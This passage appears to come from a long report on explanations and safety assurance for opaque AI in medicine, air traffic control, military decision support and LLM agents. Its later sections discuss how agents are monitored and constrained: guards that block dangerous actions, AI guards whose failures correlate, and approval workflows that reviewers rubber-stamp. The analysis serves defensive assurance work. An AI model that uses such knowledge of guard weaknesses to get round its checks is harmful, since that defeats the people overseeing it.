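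Babic and colleagues have less support for their inference that an unfaithful explanation is unlikely to help. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments on both sides. In one from 2018, explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. In another, people reported similar trust in a system when its explanations contained no real information. But Senoner and colleagues found in 2024 that radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with saliency maps than with the opaque system alone. Experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

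### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Studies often report only how accurate people are with and without explanations. That can hide an increase in the number of errors they accept.

Suppose an AI system advises doctors on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Doctors who reject correct advice get the diagnosis wrong, and those who reject wrong advice get it right half the time. Suppose also that explanations make the doctors more willing to follow all of the system's advice, right or wrong.

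| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct diagnoses in total | 71 | 81 |

Accuracy rises by 10 points because most of the advice is good, but the doctors now accept 10 of the system's errors instead of 6. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers therefore have to include wrong advice and report separately how often people follow it. Some studies don't do this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, reports a benefit from explanations but tested only correct advice.

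### A trial with deliberately biased AI

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately included wrong AI advice. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays and laboratory results. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

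The researchers asked each clinician to judge two cases without AI and six with it. The advice came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a model they had deliberately biased in the other three. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the advice and 231 to see the advice alone. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
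|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from the biased advice was much larger than the benefit from the standard advice. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore rules out heat maps as a complete remedy, though they could still recover a useful part of the loss.

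In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the trial, Malcom and Smith describe a model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps gave a clue to this bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density. To benefit from the clue, a clinician had to notice that the colour was on the bones, work out that the model was responding to age, and then discount its advice. Jabbour says clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it means.

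The trial used written cases, so no patient was at risk. Clinicians might be more careful with real patients, or less careful on a busy ward, where they have less time to study a heat map.

Other imaging studies have found only small benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it reviewed, about 16 percent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent without AI to 87.7 percent with its predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

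Some results are more encouraging. In an experiment described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But this combined measure could improve just because clinicians accepted more correct advice, even if they caught no more errors.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can give written reasons for its own diagnosis. These are easier to read than a heat map, but they may not match the computation that produced the diagnosis, and they can sound convincing even when they are wrong.

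*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of AI advice with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, a model several generations old by 2026. The advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

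Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 points above those who saw a single diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The data on wrong advice give that conclusion limited support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with a single diagnosis. With the ranked list, they followed it 80 percent of the time, perhaps because seeing five named options made them less likely to think of a sixth. Step-by-step reasoning avoided the list's harm but was no better than a single diagnosis with almost no explanation. These percentages come from very few cases, since the step-by-step version was wrong on only four of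 the 20.

Some of the gain may also have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage when they analyzed only the cases that all three versions got right or all three got wrong.

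GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting its correct answers than they gained by rejecting its wrong ones. An explanation that made them more sceptical of all its answers, right or wrong, could have lowered their accuracy further.

### Experience and training

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, but it also affects experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

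| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The researchers made the system seem reliable and then fail often, so the size of the effect may be different in real screening.

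AI training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

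Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. The doctors could choose whether to look at the advice, so making its use voluntary did not protect them.

Doctors may be less easily influenced in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial with real patients in which researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But such a comparison could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a dangerous error.

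Telling doctors when to be suspicious of AI advice may work better than explaining the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The six recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1 this time, and three again contained errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations.

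The coloured rating works more like a second opinion than an explanation, because it does not show how ChatGPT reached its answer. It is useful only if the other models do not make the same mistake. Those models may detect errors that researchers plant in one model's answer more easily than natural errors, which could come from training data the models share.

A hospital could also require clinicians to form their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces uncritical reliance on AI. It takes more time, so it would suit reading a difficult scan better than responding to an alarm.

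### Air traffic controllers

Many conflicts between aircraft have several safe solutions, so a controller may reject a good suggestion because they would have chosen another. The European project MAHALO used simulations to study two possible remedies: showing controllers more about how the software reached its advice, and matching the advice to each controller's style.

Matching software's suggestions to a controller's own habits could reduce pointless disagreement, but it could also hide errors. If a controller habitually leaves too little room behind a fast aircraft, the software may suggest the same thing, and the controller is unlikely to object. A study that measured only whether controllers accepted suggestions would count this as a success.

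Work on explaining reinforcement learning to controllers is at an earlier stage. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a small neural network to steer one simulated aircraft across a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide while avoiding a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the network could turn the aircraft five degrees left or right, or keep it straight.

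The researchers then calculated how sensitive the network's choice was to each input:

saliency = ∂*Q*max / ∂*s*

Here *s* is the situation, including the aircraft's position and heading, and *Q*max is the total future reward the network predicts for its best available turn. A large value means that a small change in that input would change the prediction a lot. The researchers plotted the values as bar charts. While the aircraft was passing the no-fly zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates were the highest, which they interpret as the network concentrating on safety.

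That interpretation goes further than the evidence. The no-fly zone appears to have stayed in the same place throughout training, so the network could have learned to avoid the middle of the square without using the zone's coordinates. High bars for those coordinates don't show that it would avoid a zone somewhere else. Moving the zone and watching where the aircraft went would be a better test.

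No controllers took part in the study, so it provides no evidence about whether the charts would help them. The charts would also be of little use for checking a suggested heading, because a bar for "distance to target" does not show whether the heading is safe. A line on the radar screen showing where the aircraft would go is more useful because the controller can compare it with the other traffic.

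### What explanations are good for

Hatherley and colleagues argue that opacity causes several problems and that no single method will solve them all. The evidence supports this, because explanations are more useful for some tasks than for others.

The strongest case for explanations is in debugging a model before approval. An explanation can be useful even if it is partly wrong, because engineers can test it by changing the data or running the model again. For instance, heat maps that highlighted a metal marker on chest X-rays gave researchers a reason to look for differences between hospitals. Even Babic and colleagues, who oppose an explanation requirement, accept that researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses. But a heat map that shows nothing suspicious is poor evidence that a model has no shortcuts, and Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed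 to reveal them. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) want developers to test the explanations too, by measuring whether they are stable and match what influences the model.

Accident investigators can also test an explanation by rerunning the model, if the maker has kept the inputs and the exact version. Babic and colleagues warn that an explanation may mislead investigators, particularly if a product contains several opaque parts that each need their own explanation. Few experiments seem to have tested whether explanations lead investigators to the right cause, so the case for this use rests mostly on reasoning.

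The evidence that explanations help is weakest when someone is checking advice about one patient or one pair of aircraft. A few studies found that explanations helped users reject errors, but the trial with biased models found no clear benefit. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong advice about as often as those who saw only its diagnosis. Unlike engineers and investigators, clinicians and controllers usually can't test an explanation before acting on it.

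Explanations can also help a product gain acceptance, though not reliably. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites a review in which clear, clinically relevant explanations increased clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or reduced it. More trust helps if doctors have been ignoring a good system, but makes things worse if the system is poor.

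### Rules that rely on a human reviewer

US law exempts some clinical software from device regulation partly because doctors can review the basis for its advice. The evidence casts doubt on how much protection this gives, because a doctor may read the basis and still accept a wrong recommendation. This is another reason to favour advice that doctors can confirm independently, for example with a laboratory test.

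In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman finds a good case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The usual reason for the distinction is that a person checks the other systems' advice, so it matters how many errors reviewers catch. If a network gave wrong advice about 100 patients and the reviewers performed like the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, about 55 patients would still get a wrong result. With inexperienced radiologists, about 80 would. A safety case based on reviewers catching nearly every error would greatly understate the risk.

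Developers often don't examine the wider working environment in which an AI system is used. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects on the safety of AI and autonomous systems, including work in health care and air traffic control. Only one, on ambulance calls in Wales, had used a method for studying that environment.

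Regulators could ask the maker to measure directly how often users catch the software's errors. The maker would plant known errors in the software's advice, give it to typical users under realistic time pressure, and report how often they followed the right advice and how often the wrong advice. To estimate the share of errors caught to within five percentage points, the maker would need up to about 385 decisions on wrong advice, or about 130 doctors who each see three planted errors. It would need somewhat more doctors because one doctor's three answers are likely to resemble each other.

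## Which of these requirements carry over to other high-stakes uses of opaque AI?

Most of the requirements carry over to uses that share three features with the civilian ones: someone can later check whether the software was right, similar cases recur, and an outside body can refuse approval. Much military decision support lacks these features. A general-purpose language model that works as an agent has no fixed task, and its supplier may change it without notice. In both cases, limits on what the software can do carry over better than requirements that depend on measuring how often it is right.

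### Seven requirements and what they depend on

Health care and air traffic control have seven working requirements in common, though each sector is stricter about some than about others.

| Requirement | Health care | Air traffic control | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intended use | The maker names the condition, patients and users | The provider defines the change and the conditions it covers | A task narrow enough for people to list its hazards |
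| Evidence scaled to harm | Accuracy tests for most devices, trials for a few | Stricter development and checks where failure could do more harm | A measurable right answer and many similar cases, or a design that engineers can trace |
| Independent assessor | The FDA or a notified body can refuse the product | The regulator can review the safety case and withhold approval | Power to refuse, and access to the evidence |
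| Realistic human role | A clinician usually decides, but misses many of the software's errors | A controller or traffic manager decides | Enough time, and information from outside the software |
| Tested fallback | Ordinary care continues, as when a radiologist reads every scan anyway | Separate alarms, manual working and less traffic | A safe state that staff can reach without the software |
| Controlled updates | A new application, or a plan the regulator approved in advance | Evidence tied to a known version | An operator who knows which version is running |
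| Incident reporting | Weak, because reports seldom reveal a model's errors | Strong, thanks to radar recordings and confidential reports | Visible failures, and staff who can report them without punishment |

None of the seven requirements obliges anyone to follow the steps of a model's calculation. Air traffic control comes closest, because its software standards require engineers to trace software requirements to code, but European regulators plan to accept other evidence for learned components. Opacity matters mainly because it makes developers rely more on measured performance.

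Test results can stop being valid when the environment changes. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the drone. A hospital or control centre changes more slowly than a battlefield, so its staff have time to repeat the tests.

The timing of the assessor's involvement also matters. According to the National Academies, the FAA usually works with aircraft developers from early in a project, while the US road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. Early involvement is especially useful for an opaque model, because an assessor who arrives late cannot tell from the parameters which data the developers left out.

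The next table applies the list to two harder cases.

| Requirement | Military decision support | Language model as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intended use | Transfers to narrow tools; fails for all-purpose assistants | Needs altering: list the permitted actions |
| Evidence scaled to harm | Transfers to physical predictions; fails for most forecasts of human behaviour | Needs altering: test whole tasks, and use conventional limits against the worst harms |
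| Independent assessor | Needs altering: someone outside the chain of command with access to secrets | Needs altering: the assessor also needs information from the model's supplier |
| Realistic human role | Needs altering: cap the number of decisions per reviewer | Needs altering: keep approval for the few actions that staff cannot undo |
| Tested fallback | Transfers if staff keep their skills | Transfers, most easily where physical limits are measurable |
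| Controlled updates | Needs altering: opponents adapt, so updates must be faster | Transfers with a fixed version; fails if the supplier can change the model without notice |
| Incident reporting | Needs altering: share reports in confidence | Transfers, with help from the agent's logs |

### Military decision support

A military decision support system gives commanders information, options or forecasts, but people still make the decision. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed systems that companies were advertising and governments were requesting. The systems' uses included mapping enemy forces, planning supplies, matching weapons to targets and forecasting political unrest.

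Some of these tools have a clear intended use. One works out which areas an observer, such as a sniper, could see from a given point, and engineers can test it by going there and looking. At the other extreme, Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" based on a language model, which identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to uncrewed vehicles. Operators are likely to use such a system for tasks that nobody has tested. The main safety claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, applies only while a system operates "within its defined scope", so an assistant with no defined scope cannot support that claim.

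The larger problem is a lack of evidence. Weather forecasts work because meteorologists understand the physics and have enormous amounts of data. Uprisings follow no known physical law, and Probasco and colleagues put the number of past examples at hundreds at most. They suggest that a system could report that unrest followed in 90 percent of cases with the same warning signs, instead of reporting a 90 percent chance of an uprising. That is more accurate, but the commander also needs to know how many cases there were. If unrest followed in nine of ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent.

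In military targeting, the right answer may never become known. The IDx-DR trial could compare the software with expert graders who had better images of the same eyes. After an air strike, there may be no reliable way to establish who was in the building. If the only check is whether intelligence officers agreed with the software, a mistake they share with it will count as a success.

A model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Germany because the landscape looks different. An enemy can make this problem worse by creating such differences on purpose, with decoys or camouflage, and will look for whatever fools the software most often. The statistical methods used for medical devices assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, so they give no guarantee against someone who is trying to make them different.

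These problems make safety depend more on the person who reviews the output, but that person may have very little time. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which AI identifies 100 potential targets a day, while people identify 50 a year. Fifty a year allows about a week for each. An officer who reviewed 100 in a ten-hour shift would have six minutes for each, and much of the information might come from the software under review.

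The organisation can also remove human review. According to press reports cited by Probasco and colleagues, Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems had extensive oversight before October 2023, after which a policy change ended the practice of checking results one by one. Software tests would not have revealed this change because it was made to the rules for using the systems. If a safety argument relies on human review, a minimum time per decision should be a condition of use that a local commander cannot waive.

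The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives no civilian regulator the power to refuse them. International humanitarian law and national rules still apply.

Secrecy does not rule out structured assurance, however. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites 2014 evidence that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in a standard graphical notation. This shows that armed forces can set out a safety argument for others to challenge, although aircraft safety cases deal mainly with accidents, not with whether a commander chose the right target.

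Probasco and colleagues want commanders to set criteria for using each system and to withdraw it when conditions change. They also recommend exams for operators, frequent reassessment of units, an AI safety officer in each unit and records of harm. These measures are sensible, but most stay inside the chain of command. A commander who needs to decide quickly is badly placed to judge a tool meant to speed up decisions, so the safety officer would need the power to suspend the system without that commander's consent.

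They also want armed forces to publish some incident reports. Publication could prevent similar failures elsewhere and help a rival state recognise that an apparent attack was a malfunction. But an enemy could also learn from these reports how to make the software fail. A confidential reporting scheme like NASA's for aviation would keep much of the benefit.

### A language model as an agent in a hospital or utility

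Suppose a hospital and an electricity company use the same general-purpose language model, which neither of them built. The hospital lets it read patient records, book scans and order drugs. The electricity company lets it read sensor data and operate switches on the grid.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why a general-purpose model is harder to assure than software with one function. Engineers can work out the hazards of a mammogram reader from its task and setting, but for a general-purpose model they would have to consider every task and every setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a safety case for a highly capable model need not be limited to one use. A broad safety case may suit a developer deciding whether to release the model, but it is of little help to a hospital, whose hazards depend on its own patients, staff and procedures.

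The hospital can replace the missing intended use with a list of permitted actions. It might let the agent book a scan and propose a prescription, but not send the prescription or change a dose. Staff can still ask the agent anything, but the list limits the harm a bad answer can do directly.

Testing the agent is harder than testing a classifier. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI systems have no stable set of right answers to test against. Developers often compare them with people or older systems that nobody formally certified, so "no worse than before" may be a low standard. The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the documents it can search and the tools it can use. A hospital that rewrites those instructions may therefore invalidate earlier tests without changing the model.

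Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and errors are independent, about 2 percent of its 20-step tasks will contain an error, or about ten a day if it does 500 such tasks daily. Testers should therefore measure performance on complete tasks, including whether the agent notices and corrects its own mistakes.

The National Academies conclude that existing methods of mathematical verification cannot scale up to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such agents. Researchers mostly test these methods on small image datasets, with networks far smaller than current image-recognition systems.

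The most promising requirement to carry over is the fallback, conventional software that blocks dangerous actions. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power as a model. One system runs the plant, a second steps in when the plant strays from its safe range, and a shutdown system built to the strictest standards stops the reactor if necessary. The second system does not have to be perfect, because its main value is in making costly emergency shutdowns rare. An opaque model could handle some of the routine operation of a system built this way without weakening the final safeguard.

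Conventional guards suit the electricity company better than the hospital. A conventional program can refuse to switch on a line while a repair crew is working on it, and protective equipment can disconnect a line when the current exceeds a fixed limit. Both checks use simple facts that do not come from the model. In the hospital, a program can compare a dose with the patient's weight and recorded allergies, but it can't tell whether the agent got the diagnosis wrong and chose a drug to match. A guard that could judge the diagnosis would probably need AI of its own, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard such guards as weakly assured at best.

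Using another AI system as the guard still has some value. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a telecommunications engineer recommends that one AI system produce code and a separate, independent one produce the guardrails around it, much as companies keep developers and testers apart. But separate systems can fail on the same cases. If the agent and the guard each fail once in 10,000 cases, and the guard fails in one in ten of the cases where the agent does, both fail a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove independence, because some situations are hard for every system.

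The aviation approach can fail outright when a model is updated. As Lee and colleagues note, aircraft software stays fixed after certification, whereas the supplier of a language model may change it outside the user's control. A hospital can pay for a fixed version, require notice of changes, and repeat its tests before accepting a new version. Without those contract terms, its safety evidence may apply to a model that is no longer running.

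Lee and colleagues propose a safety case that is updated with new test and monitoring results throughout the system's life. A government body or accredited outside reviewer would check the case, and a registry would keep the approved versions. This is a reasonable way to handle frequent changes, but someone still has to judge whether the system remains safe enough in light of the new data. Someone also needs the authority to stop the system while the evidence is out of date.

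The agent also needs a workable division of labour with staff. If it asks for approval hundreds of times a shift, staff will probably approve most requests without much thought, given how many errors reviewers miss in experiments. The hospital could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and find out beforehand who would have time to give it. Preston and colleagues describe a project on ambulance calls in which researchers used interviews and observation to study the staff, their tasks and tools, the organisation and the surroundings. A hospital could use the same methods to learn, for example, whether the nurse who is supposed to approve orders at night also answers the ward's phone.

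Finally, staff have to be able to carry on without the agent. When Britain's flight-plan system stopped in 2023, NATS cut traffic while staff entered plans by hand. A hospital can't cut emergency admissions so easily. It would need enough trained staff to take over, and a record of every task the agent had started but not finished.

### Does civilian practice justify keeping opaque AI out?

Hospitals allow opaque AI, and air traffic control keeps it out of aircraft separation mainly because the safety evidence is missing. This weakens the argument that opaque AI should be excluded from war or critical infrastructure because even hospitals and air traffic control refuse it.

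A narrower version of the argument is stronger. In neither sector do regulators knowingly let an opaque system make urgent, irreversible decisions alone without evidence that it is safe enough. IDx-DR reaches a result by itself, but it was tested in a trial and screens for a disease that develops slowly. That standard would rule out a system that selected people to attack, with little real review and no way to check its errors. It would allow a tool that predicts when a truck's engine will fail.

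Civilian practice is also an imperfect guide to where opaque AI should be used. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm despite its weaknesses, so acceptance by a careful profession does not show that a system is safe. Opaque AI may also be absent from a field because regulators wrote the rules for older software, rather than because it is unsafe.

The opposing argument is that excluding opaque models also harms people, although they are harder to identify. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers with far fewer readings. It isn't yet clear how many lives that saved, but a ban on opaque models would have prevented anyone from finding out. The National Academies also list expected benefits in areas with too few skilled people or too little warning, such as surgery, electricity supply and flood response. The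 New Lines Institute (2026) argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work has sharply limited its economic benefits and will continue to do so.

Strict safety requirements could keep automated cars off the road even if they would save many lives. Bloomfield and Rushby put American road deaths at about 35,000 a year. If automated cars did all the driving and halved the death rate, about 17,500 fewer people would die each year. Yet they report wide agreement that such cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, partly because the public would not tolerate thousands of deaths caused by machines. A regulator who enforced even the lower target would reject a car 50 times safer than a human driver.

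But regulators do not know in advance that an automated car is safer. Human drivers have slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that an automated car is no worse, its maker would need nearly 300 million miles of driving without a fatal accident. In practice, regulators must therefore often choose between a ban and limited use that produces evidence while people or conventional software prevent the worst outcomes.

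That middle course is possible only if the limited use produces evidence. A hospital can follow its patients, and a utility can compare predicted faults with actual ones. An army that cannot tell which of its strikes hit the right people will learn little from more strikes. It also cannot show that excluding the software leads to more deaths, because it would need the same missing measurements. Excluding the software would still reduce military capacity, since a force without such tools may decide more slowly than its opponent. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses they describe are not necessarily reasons to avoid these systems altogether. That conclusion is convincing for supply planning but much less so for choosing human targets.

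### Where the recommendations disagree

The National Academies start from the gap between machine learning and safety-critical engineering. The best image classifier they cite was right 97 percent of the time on a standard test, whereas safety-critical systems commonly have to keep their error rate to one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the classifier's errors are measured per picture and safety limits are usually set in failures per hour. Still, no plausible improvement in the classifier alone would close a gap that large.

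The National Academies want engineers to build systems that stay safe when the learned part fails, for instance by adding radar to a camera. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but they differ from the National Academies on how far to trust the learned part. The National Academies call for research to make it more dependable. For example, a model might report its own uncertainty, so that the system could act on confident answers and use another method for the rest. They acknowledge that engineers cannot check some of the assumptions behind this before deployment, including whether the training data vary in the ways that matter. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the model as little as possible and rely on conventional guards. Their approach gives stronger assurance where a simple guard exists. Where none exists, as with a medical diagnosis, the research that the National Academies want is hard to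 do without.

They also disagree about who should do the checking. The National Academies want manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, with review boards like those that oversee experiments on people. A publicly funded, independent body would collect reports of accidents and near misses, publish safety analyses, and keep changing the test scenarios so that developers could not design systems just to pass them. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that outsiders can anticipate the hazards of new technology. They favour voluntary or compulsory scrutiny inside the companies that develop it, along with public disclosure, and they prefer an assurance case for each system to a general code of practice.

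The FAA already lets some of a manufacturer's engineers carry out checks on the agency's behalf, because they know the product best. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this invites regulatory capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the company, and cite the scandal over the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software. Their argument supports making developers write the safety case, but it is a weak reason to let them approve it.

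Researchers working on safety cases for AI in 2026 disagree about how much of the traditional method will survive. Feakins and colleagues think most of it applies. They criticise safety cases for the most advanced models because these concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests. They argue that a jet engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. They want developers to record hazards from the start, state which risks remain and who accepts them, and continue this work until the system is withdrawn. They also note that advanced AI lacks the established industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive their safety requirements.

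Lee and colleagues think the traditional method is not enough by itself, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They give more weight to observed behaviour and to comparisons with existing systems. The two groups agree that the case must continue after release, so they mainly disagree about what counts as good evidence.

Which requirements carry over may depend on who is writing the safety case. A model's developer knows which data it used and which risks it tried to remove, so it can reasonably be asked to justify those decisions. A hospital that rents the model usually knows none of this, so it has to rely on its own tests, the limits it places on the agent and whatever the supplier agrees to disclose. If the supplier discloses nothing and keeps the right to change the model, the hospital can still make a case for letting the agent draft letters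 that staff will check, but not for letting it order drugs.
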